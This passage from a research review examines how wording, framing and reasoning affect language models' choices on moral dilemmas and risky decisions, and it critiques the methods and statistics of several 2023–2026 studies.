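Huang then had letters stand for "yes" and "no" and varied which letter meant which. Sonnet 4.5's remaining preference for one verdict was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The model had favored a particular word and a particular position on the page, and had no general tendency to reject what it was asked about.

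This explanation doesn't make the bias harmless, because someone who asks Sonnet 4.5 a yes–no question about a moral dilemma may still get an answer that depends on which verb the question uses.

Neutrality probably doesn't explain why models answered "no" to both questions. A person who neither approves of nor opposes an action can fairly answer that way, but when Huang let models answer in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action. Those answers also agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales.

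### Newer and larger models are not always steadier

Huang found that neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of −0.74, slightly better than that of the larger Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no gap with its reasoning off. Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's larger models, favored particular words, positions and labels when its thinking was off, though these biases were small at its maximum reasoning setting.

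Some newer models had a different problem. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off was nearly consistent on ordinary yes–no questions, with a gap of −0.08. When letters stood for the answers, it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, even after Huang balanced the letters and their order. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who ask Luna plain yes–no questions are unlikely to notice this weakness.

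Comparing models by their gaps can also be misleading because some models have firmer opinions than others. Huang describes the two probabilities with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The number θ is how strongly the model favors the course of action on rating scales, m is how far the wording pushes it, and s is how gradually it moves from rejecting to supporting.

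Suppose a model has m = 0.2 and s = 0.1 (invented values). On a dilemma where it is evenly divided (θ = 0), it supports the action 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. On a dilemma where θ = 0.8, it supports the action more than 99% of the time under both. The wording shifts the model's leaning by the same amount in both cases, but the gap in support is 76 points on the first dilemma and almost zero on the second.

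A larger model could therefore seem steadier just because it leans more strongly one way on the dilemmas in the test. GPT-5.4 mini was close to evenly divided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, and the choice between "yes" and "no" still had little effect on it, so its resistance was real. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly divided on only three, and its small gap was the net result of two larger effects in opposite directions.

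### "Should" and "should not"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun argue that investment in alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, matters more than the number of parameters. They tested 23 models on 14 ethical scenarios, including one about stealing to pay for medical care. Each model said 30 times whether it agreed with each of these statements:

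1. They should take the action.
2. They should not take the action.
3. They should pursue the goal even if it involves the action.
4. They should not pursue the goal if it involves the action.

Agreeing with statement 1 or 3, or disagreeing with statement 2 or 4, counts as support for the action. The fragility score for a scenario is the highest level of support across the four statements minus the lowest. It runs from 0 for a model that never changes its position to 1 for one that reverses completely.

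Small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had an average fragility score of 0.81. American and Chinese commercial models each averaged 0.36. Elkins and Chun say model size can't explain this difference, because the correlation between size and fragility was only −0.26 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

That evidence is too weak to rule out an effect of size. The reported p-value implies that the correlation was based on only about 14 or 15 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. The two groups differ in size as well as alignment training, since the open models had at most about eight billion parameters. Within model families, the larger model usually did better on the study's own scores.

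| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion: 0.89 | 3 billion: 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion: 0.79 | 8 billion: 0.79 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion: 0.78 | 235 billion: 0.50 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 0.71 | Sonnet: 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini: 0.34 | GPT-5.1: 0.20 |

The Ministral and Qwen3 scores are averages of the figures Elkins and Chun give for each subject area. These pairs aren't perfect comparisons because the small Qwen3 is a compressed version, the large one also handles images, and GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 is newer still but scored 0.41 by the same calculation, worse than both.

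The Claude result conflicts with Huang's, in which Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly larger gap than Haiku 4.5. Elkins and Chun told the models to think through the ethical considerations before deciding, while Huang's result comes from models with thinking turned off. Which of two models has the larger gap may differ from one test to another.

### What the small models were doing

Elkins and Chun say the small open models often endorsed an action even when the statement said people should not take it. They suggest that these models respond to words such as "rob the store" and overlook the "not".

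The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the small models mostly disagreed with whatever they read. They disagreed with statement 1 in 71% of answers, statement 2 in 80%, statement 3 in 54% and statement 4 in 97%. The models in the study by Cheung and colleagues similarly tended to answer "no". A model that always disagrees gets a fragility score of exactly 1, the score the open model OLMo 3 7B got. American commercial models disagreed with 75% of the "should" statements but only 40% of the "should not" statements, so they were better at rejecting the action under both wordings.

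Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can consistently disagree with both "they should do it" and "they should not do it". Their answers would still get a high fragility score.

Chance can raise the score, which is the difference between the highest and lowest of four results. With 30 answers per statement, a model that had a 50% chance of supporting an action under every statement would score about 0.19 on average. Elkins and Chun call anything below 0.2 robust. Chance doesn't explain the high scores, though, since fragility was no lower when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers.

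The subject of the question also made a large difference. Questions about business and money produced some of the highest scores, while a question about patient confidentiality produced almost no change. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) also found that many models changed their positions on moral dilemmas when the wording changed.

### Reacting as people do

A large model can respond to a frame much as people do. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment and gave each a more positive or negative slant. People and eleven models then judged the sentiment of the slanted texts. Every model's reactions correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher.

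The correlation doesn't show whether the models were steadier than people. It measures whether two sets of reactions follow the same pattern, so a model whose reactions were all twice as large as people's could still correlate perfectly with them. Judging sentiment is also different from making a decision, because a reader who notices a cheerful slant on bad news hasn't made a mistake.

Another difficulty is that the disease problem probably appears many times in large models' training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model took the sure option nearly every time in both frames, so its framing gap was close to zero. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time in the gain frame and 37.5% in the loss frame.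 That 62-point gap is larger than the one Tversky and Kahneman found in students.

The gap rose to 79 points on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine, so the model can't have been simply repeating the published result for the disease problem. It may have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to change their minds, and changed its answers accordingly.

The model's near-zero gap without the name is also weak evidence that its choices don't depend on wording, because it chose the sure option almost every time. Researchers would learn more from unfamiliar problems on which the model's choices are split almost evenly.

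### How current the evidence is

Most of these studies tested models that are now old. The newest models Knipper and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and Shafiei and colleagues collected their models' answers in May of that year. Elkins and Chun included the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Only Huang tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and companies have since released more capable ones.

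Huang's questions were also about approving and opposing, so they don't show how those models respond to gains and losses. Two studies from late 2026 did test gain and loss frames. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang and colleagues' study of high-stakes advice, found an effect in all seven models, and its size varied considerably between model families. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly, because other researchers had found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

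## Does training a model to reason, or letting it reason longer, remove the effect?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gains and losses. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. The reasoning models came close to maximizing expected payoff and chose consistently across gains and losses, while the conversational models were less consistent than the people. By contrast, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

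The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different kinds of questions and scored the answers differently. Reasoning helps most when a calculation can settle the answer. Few researchers have tested whether it removes the framing effect in choices that calculation can't settle, like the disease problem.

### Reasoning models as payoff maximizers

Ge and colleagues used three pairs of options. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain gain of $3,500. Its loss version offered an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The average gain or loss from the gamble is 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000, so this chooser takes the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss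 in the loss version.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers that correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a chooser who follows expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and only 0.14 for people. The figure for people is low partly because the researchers picked problems on which people tend to depart from expected payoff.

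To find the cause, they compared open models that come in a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, in which the probability of choosing option A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

The number β describes how reliably a model picks the option it values more. A model with β near zero chooses almost at random, and the researchers capped β at 1,000. If two options differ in value by 0.01, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, a model with β = 57 picks the better one 64% of the time, and a model with β = 1,000 almost always does.

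| Family and size | Conversational version: β for gains / losses | Reasoning version: β for gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more reliable in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues credit training in mathematical reasoning, and the intermediate versions of Olmo suggest that the first stage of that training, in which the model learns to imitate examples, is the part that matters. After that stage, the reasoning Olmo already had β values of 1,000 and 509, and the later stages, including reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference. Developers built the conversational Olmo from the same first-stage model, so in this pair, training for conversation made the model less reliable.

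Model size made little difference when the question stated the odds. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning Olmo had the same β values as the 7-billion-parameter one. Size seemed to help more when the models had to work out the odds from a list of 20 or 100 past results. On those questions, the β values of the small reasoning Qwen fell to 7 and 0.8, while those of the 30-billion-parameter one stayed near 600. But the two Qwen models belong to different generations, and the larger reasoning Olmo was no more reliable than the smaller one on the same task.

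Asking conversational models to show their mathematics did not have the same effect as training them to reason. Most models came closer to maximizing payoff when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for a mathematical one. The prompt mentioned the choice before the explanation, so many models may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

### Is this invariance or the reflection effect?

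Ge and colleagues measure what they call frame consistency as

1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of answers choosing a given option, such as the gamble. A model gets the full score if it takes the gamble 90% of the time under gains and 10% of the time under losses. In an ordinary framing experiment this would be a huge framing effect, since an invariant chooser takes the gamble equally often in both versions.

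The formula makes sense only because the payoffs change sign. Participants win money in one version and lose it in the other. The appendix lists each option with the word "lose" in brackets, and the fitted model treats the payoffs in the loss version as negative numbers. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's problem about being $300 or $500 richer, this one has no starting sum to make the totals equal. The two versions therefore state different facts, so the result concerns the reflection effect, not invariance.

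The score isn't a good measure of the reflection effect either. The table applies it to the $5,000 gamble.

| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Shows a complete reflection effect | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A person with the strongest possible reflection effect gets a perfect score, while a cautious person who prefers certainty in both versions gets zero, even though that preference is consistent with expected utility theory.

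The comparison with people is therefore unreliable. In the researchers' fitted model, people split almost evenly whenever they faced losses. If p(loss) is 50%, the score for that pair can't fall below 0.5, whatever people do under gains. An AI model that nearly always gives the same answer can score zero. The order of the options also matters, because it strongly influenced the conversational models. A model that always picks the first option is unaffected by the change from gains to losses, and it gets zero if the researchers compare the two with the options in the same order.

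There is better evidence that conversational models answer differently when the same choice is framed differently. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models only the short scenarios, with every topic in both frames. The framing gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with the usual 20 to 30 points in people. All six models answered directly, and nobody has published the same test with reasoning switched on.

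The experiment by Ge and colleagues gives an indirect reason to expect reasoning models to do better. Maximizing expected payoff means valuing outcomes linearly, which is one of Tversky and Kahneman's two ways to secure invariance. But in the disease problem both programs save 200 people on average, so a model that calculates this correctly still has to break the tie, and the wording could determine which program it picks.

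### Kraishan's test of longer reasoning

Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Five scenarios test framing, and the rest test five other biases, such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version that contains the biasing feature, and the model answers on a 7- or 11-point scale. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each reasoning setting, 12,350 calls in total.

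The score for a scenario is

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (number of options − 1),

where k is +1 or −1 and should make a positive score mean a shift in the human direction. If a model's average answer moves from option 7 to option 4 on an 11-option scale, and k is +1, then s = −3 / 10 = −0.3. The magnitude of this shift is 0.3.

In all four families, the reasoning model had a slightly larger average magnitude than its comparison model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 it was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. For DeepSeek it was 0.275 and 0.249, and for Qwen 0.301 and 0.287. The average difference across families was +0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074 (p = .157). This makes a large overall improvement from reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes models more biased.

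That average could still hide an improvement in framing alone, because only a sixth of the scenarios test framing. If reasoning reduced the framing score by 0.1 and left the other biases unchanged, the average would fall by less than 0.02.

The comparisons also differ in quality. Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with separate conversational models, which may differ in other ways.

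### The limits that didn't limit reasoning

Kraishan tried to vary the length of reasoning by setting a maximum number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models actually used per answer.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
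| 1,024 tokens | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 tokens | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 tokens | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits but rarely used much of the tokens allowed. The service relaying requests to GPT-5.1 converts a token limit into a general level of effort, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits. At the 1,024-token setting, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 52% of Qwen3's went over. A study that recorded only the requested limits would have wrongly reported an eightfold increase in reasoning.

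Kraishan avoided this mistake by analyzing the tokens each model actually used. For Claude, each doubling of tokens changed the average magnitude by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's magnitude rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but this effectively compares no reasoning with about 117 tokens of it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable trend.

These results cover only short reasoning. The longest averages for a single scenario were around 3,400 tokens, and a model can write far more on a hard problem. The management scenarios may not have been hard enough to prompt longer reasoning.

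Framing is also difficult to assess from five scenarios. Repeated answers reduce the noise in each scenario's score but don't show how the model would respond to a different scenario. Kraishan rightly treats the scenario as the unit of evidence, which leaves four degrees of freedom for each bias. The reported test statistic implies that the framing scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across scenarios. If the effect of reasoning varied as much, its margin of error would be about ±0.12, so reasoning could cut the framing effect by a third without Kraishan detecting it.

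### Did framing run backward?

The framing score was negative in all seven models and averaged −0.336, a shift of about two steps on a seven-option scale in the opposite direction from humans. It was the only reversal among the six biases that remained statistically significant when Kraishan tested it across scenarios (p = .010 after correction for multiple tests).

Malberg and colleagues had found the opposite with the full benchmark. Their 20 older models averaged a framing score of +0.41, the same direction as humans, even though the prompt let each model reason freely before it chose. Kraishan suggests that newer models may have been trained so heavily to sound rational that they overcorrect.

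Another possible explanation is a sign error. Malberg and colleagues generally subtract the treatment answer from the control answer before multiplying by k. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer and reports using the benchmark's values of k as specified. If nobody adjusted k for the reversed order, a human-like shift would come out negative. It is unclear from the two papers whether this happened.

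Anchoring came out positive in Kraishan's data, as it does in people, which counts against a simple sign error. However, the benchmark's general formula can also measure an answer's distance from a reference value. If it scores anchoring that way, a sign error could reverse the other biases and leave anchoring positive. Kraishan has released the scenarios, answers and code, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the reversal is too uncertain to rely on. A sign error wouldn't change the magnitudes or the finding that reasoning didn't reduce them.

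Reversed framing effects do occur elsewhere. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of a decision model called Jev on an original and an edited framing problem. In the edited problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses, so its choices showed no framing effect. But the loss frame lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average, whereas people become more willing to gamble when outcomes are framed as losses.

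### Wars, careers and a championship game

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) also found no systematic advantage for reasoning models. Five models each answered seven scenarios 25 times per frame. Every scenario offered a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. Payne gave these choices risk scores of 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score under gains from the average under losses. A positive result means the model took more risks under losses, as people do.

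The cleanest comparison is between Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking step. OpenAI's o3 is a separate reasoning model.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
| Naval crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
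| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |

Averaged over the seven scenarios, Claude's signed effect fell from 0.41 without thinking to 0.33 with it, but the average magnitude stayed at 0.57. Thinking made Claude look more rational by the signed measure only because negative shifts cancelled more of the positive ones.

Payne's results don't support the abstract's claim that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. Across all five models, the average magnitude was 0.77 in the civilian scenarios and 0.28 in the military and trade ones. The difference is mostly due to the championship game, but without it the civilian average is still 0.32. Results did follow the human pattern more often in the military and trade scenarios (17 of 20) than in the civilian ones (8 of 15).

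The championship result probably reflects a change in the facts rather than a framing effect. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team trails by 15 points. A coach who is 15 points behind has little to lose by gambling, while one in a tied game can win with a small, safe lead. The career scenario changes the facts too. The loss version describes widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job, and the models usually took it.

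The naval and border scenarios come closer to testing invariance. The two versions of each scenario describe the same crisis and offer the same number of points of territory, although the loss version adds a warning that the losses could become permanent. In both scenarios, both reasoning models took significantly more risk in the loss version.

Their explanations suggest how this can happen despite correct arithmetic. In two answers, o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected value, then chose between them using considerations suggested by the story. In the answer about losing territory, it chose to deploy forces because negotiating would give up half the area and reward the invader. In the answer about gaining territory, it chose to negotiate because that guaranteed a gain.

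Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version written only in mathematical notation, and the framing effect vanished. Both models nearly always said the options were equally good, and when they had to pick one, they always took the certain option. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language. That may be right, but in the mathematical version Payne also told the models to maximize expected value and defined value as linear. Under that rule the starting position can't affect the answer, so the result shows that the models can follow a stated rule. A fairer test would include the same rule in the scenarios written in words.

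### When a calculation settles the choice

Reasoning models do much better on questions with a right answer, such as the choice between two surgeons in the study by Knipper and colleagues. The study includes results for several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table compares how often these models and conversational models of the same family and size gave biased answers to framing questions.

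| Family and size | Conversational | Trained on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64% | 31% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 64% | 17% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 40% | 14% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 59% | 30% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 30% | 28% |

QwQ-32B, another reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, gave biased answers 18% of the time. On this kind of question, reasoning training often reduced bias more than a large increase in size did. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning Qwen was biased less often than the 72-billion-parameter conversational Qwen2.5, which gave biased answers 44% of the time. The largest Llama, however, gained almost nothing from reasoning training.

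The advantage makes sense because a model that writes out its working can convert one surgeon's mortality rate into a success rate. But these scores count only bias toward the positive label. In the surgeon example, the better surgeon is the one whose record is given as a mortality rate, so a model biased against positive labels would also look resistant. Kraishan's magnitude counts shifts in both directions, which is one reason the two studies could give different results even for the same model.

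Firm rules seem to have a similar effect to arithmetic. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional storytelling did not change the decisions of o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1 in any of nine scenarios governed by rules. An emotional story isn't an equivalent description, but the result fits the idea that a model is hard to sway when it has a definite procedure to follow.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues used pairs of gambles with different expected payoffs, so a model that calculates has a reason to prefer one option. Payne's options have equal expected payoffs, and Kraishan's scenarios require a judgment on a scale. In these cases, the description can still determine what a model reasons about, even if the model reasons carefully.

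This explanation is incomplete, because reasoning has also helped on some questions without a right answer. It made Claude Opus 5 more consistent on Huang's moral dilemmas, and models' answers to Wang and Zhang's voting problem shifted less in trials with visible reasoning. A model that reasons about a dilemma can first decide what should be done, then work out whether that means "yes" or "no". In the voting problem, it can work out the outcomes that the question leaves unstated. Both steps translate the question into a standard description, which is Tversky and Kahneman's other way to secure invariance.

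A direct test would run one model on the mirrored scenarios of Chandramouli and Gernand with its reasoning off and then on, and record the tokens it used. It would need many unfamiliar scenarios, including some whose options have equal expected values. The reasoning models in the studies by Ge and colleagues, Kraishan and Payne date from 2025 or earlier, so the test should also include newer ones.

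## What produces the effect in a model, and what reduces it?

Any of the main stages of training could make a language model's choices depend on wording. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Instruction tuning follows, and many developers add a stage that rewards answers people rate highly.

Human writing is an obvious possible source of the effect, because it contains both people's framing effects and the research on them. gpt-oss-120B's framing gap rose sharply to 62 points when the prompt named the experiment, so it must have learned about framing research from text. But a model can learn how people behave in an experiment without behaving that way itself, so researchers need experiments on training to find the cause.

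### Does instruction tuning create the effect?

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, but didn't test gain and loss frames. Its closest test was of the certainty effect. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory people should pick the same prize both times. The certainty effect involves an attraction to a sure thing similar to that in framing effects, but it isn't a framing effect because the odds differ between the two choices.

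Each model's score is how much more often it chose the $3,000 when the money was guaranteed than when it wasn't. GPT-3 scored 0.00 before tuning, 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.67 in a later version that developers had also trained on human feedback. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.03 to 0.29. Google's T5 went from 0.09 to 0.17, which could be chance. The larger of two tuned T5 models scored higher than the smaller one.

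The low scores before tuning may be misleading, because an untuned model often doesn't respond to the content of a question. In another test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, and a model that chooses by position can't show a preference for certainty. When the researchers gave the untuned Mistral model examples of the question format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, as high as the tuned version scored without examples. Tuning may therefore have brought out a tendency Mistral already had. The other untuned models' scores stayed low even with examples.

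In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two pretrained models to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They tuned OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion) on both datasets, three times each with different random seeds, and tested the tuned models for 32 biases. The table gives average scores on the framing test by Malberg and colleagues, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the largest possible shift in the human direction.

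| Pretrained model | Tuned on the Tulu-2 data | Tuned on the Flan data | Original tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Changing the instruction data moved the score by at most 0.05, while changing the pretrained model moved it by more than 0.35. Across all 32 biases, models with the same pretraining also resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning only modifies them.

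The last column of the table casts doubt on that conclusion for framing. The original tuned T5 started from the same pretrained model and used the same collection of about 15 million instruction examples, but the researchers used only 350,000 of them and a method that adjusts fewer parameters. The original version scored 0.44, four times as high as theirs. More thorough tuning apparently gave T5 about as large a framing effect as OLMo's. Chance also matters, since the three T5 models tuned on Flan scored −0.06, 0.09 and 0.29.

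The experiment also can't show that human text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. Model families differed widely on the voting problem, but Wang and Zhang warn that their study is observational and can't show which training methods caused those differences.

Framing effects in a model may also come from the human ratings used to train it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts, including three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. A model that learns from such ratings could learn to respond to the wording. But people also rate identical prompts differently on different occasions, three pairs are very few, and the test didn't include a model trained on the ratings.

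### What happens inside the network?

A model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for where in this process a frame changes the answer. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 24,000 scenarios from ethics, medical triage, law and personal life. They reworded each scenario to favor the option the model had rejected, then measured the flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the model changed its choice.

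Their frames stressed different values, stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or made an option more vivid, rather than presenting gains and losses. Averaged over the three models, the flip rates were 41% for values, 30% for consequences and 13% for vividness. Ordinary paraphrases produced flip rates of 20%, 20% and 15% on comparable questions, so vividness had no effect beyond that of any rewording.

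The value frames may change the facts as well as the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Most readers would think these describe different posts, so some of the 41% is probably a reasonable response to a different description.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word, and a higher score makes the word more likely. If the original choice scores 2.0 higher than the alternative at some layer before the rewording and 0.5 lower afterward (invented numbers), the frame has shifted the balance by −2.5. Scenarios where the choice flipped differed from other scenarios in this shift mainly in the middle and final layers.

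This suggests that the frame affects the decision late, after the model has read and interpreted the text. The finding doesn't identify a cause, because any change of answer has to appear in the final layers. The logit lens also showed words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in scenarios about short-term consequences. The researchers interpret this as a sense of urgency, but the model may just have been continuing the prompt's theme.

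Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's hidden state whether a prompt encouraged biased thinking, with 97.8% accuracy on average. The biases included anchoring and a preference for options listed first, but the main tests didn't cover gain and loss wording.

The classifier's accuracy is not clear evidence that it detects bias. In a first version, only one of the two kinds of prompt contained a debiasing instruction, and the researchers realized that the classifier was detecting the instruction. They then gave both kinds an instruction of similar form, one to trust a mental shortcut and the other not to. The classifier could still be detecting which instruction the model had read rather than a bias in the model's decision.

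### Why size can work in both directions

Larger models resist some influences better and others worse. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a word just because it appeared earlier in the prompt. They asked models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" after various kinds of irrelevant or misleading text. The effect on a word is

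logit of the word with the added text − logit of the word without it.

If the added text falsely claims that the capital is Munich, the effect on "Munich" measures how far the claim misleads the model. If the added text is just the word "Calculator", the effect on "Calculator" measures how much the model simply copies.

| Added text | Smallest model (111 million parameters) | Largest model (13 billion) |
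|---|---|---|
| A false claim | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

These models belong to one family, Cerebras-GPT. Each effect followed a power law, proportional to Nᵇ for a model with N parameters. For false claims, b was −0.33, so each doubling in size reduced the effect by about 20%. For random words, b was +0.22, so each doubling increased the effect by about 16%. In a second family, Pythia, the effect of false claims also fell with size and the effect of random words also rose.

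Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they learned in training. Larger models therefore reject a false claim more firmly, but they are more likely to repeat "calculator" because it doesn't conflict with anything they learned.

A larger model could be less or more susceptible to framing, depending on whether the question has a right answer. When there is one, such as which of two surgeons has the better record, a larger model is better able to reject the impression left by a positive label. But in the disease problem, "400 people will die" is true, so the model's knowledge gives it no reason to discount the word "die". The word might even influence a larger model more, if that model responds more strongly to the wording of the prompt. This could explain why larger models improve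 clearly on arithmetic questions and less reliably on choices without a right answer.

Nobody has tested this explanation on framing. The models in the experiment had no instruction tuning, were tiny by current standards and completed factual sentences instead of making choices.

### Does more information help?

A framing gap can shrink because a model depends less on the wording, or because something pushes the model so strongly toward one option that it chooses that option under both frames. It matters which of these a remedy causes, because such a push can stop working as soon as the options change.

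Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether reading more about a choice reduces the framing gap. Their four scenarios put 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain. The gamble saved everything or nothing, with a one-in-three chance of success in two scenarios and a chance between 10% and 50% in the other two.

Seven information cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who was affected. Each card had a line about both options. The model first saw the scenario and the names of the cards, chose up to two, three or four to read, and then answered A or B. In another condition, it answered without any cards. The researchers randomized the order of the cards and the options, and collected 11,519 choices from six conversational models.

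The table gives the framing gap in percentage points for the original scenarios and their mirrored versions. The last column shows how often each model took the safe option under the loss frame.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards | Safe choices under losses, no cards → 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 38% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 59% → 94% |
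| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 28% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 | 5% → 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 | 23% → 34% |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met the researchers' standard for steadiness, a confidence interval wholly within 10 points of zero. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell to 36 points with two cards but then rose to 66, higher than without cards.

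When the researchers included paraphrases, GPT-4.1 met the standard from two cards and GPT-4o from three. That analysis gives the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones, and both models did better on the originals.

### Less dependence on wording, or a push toward safety?

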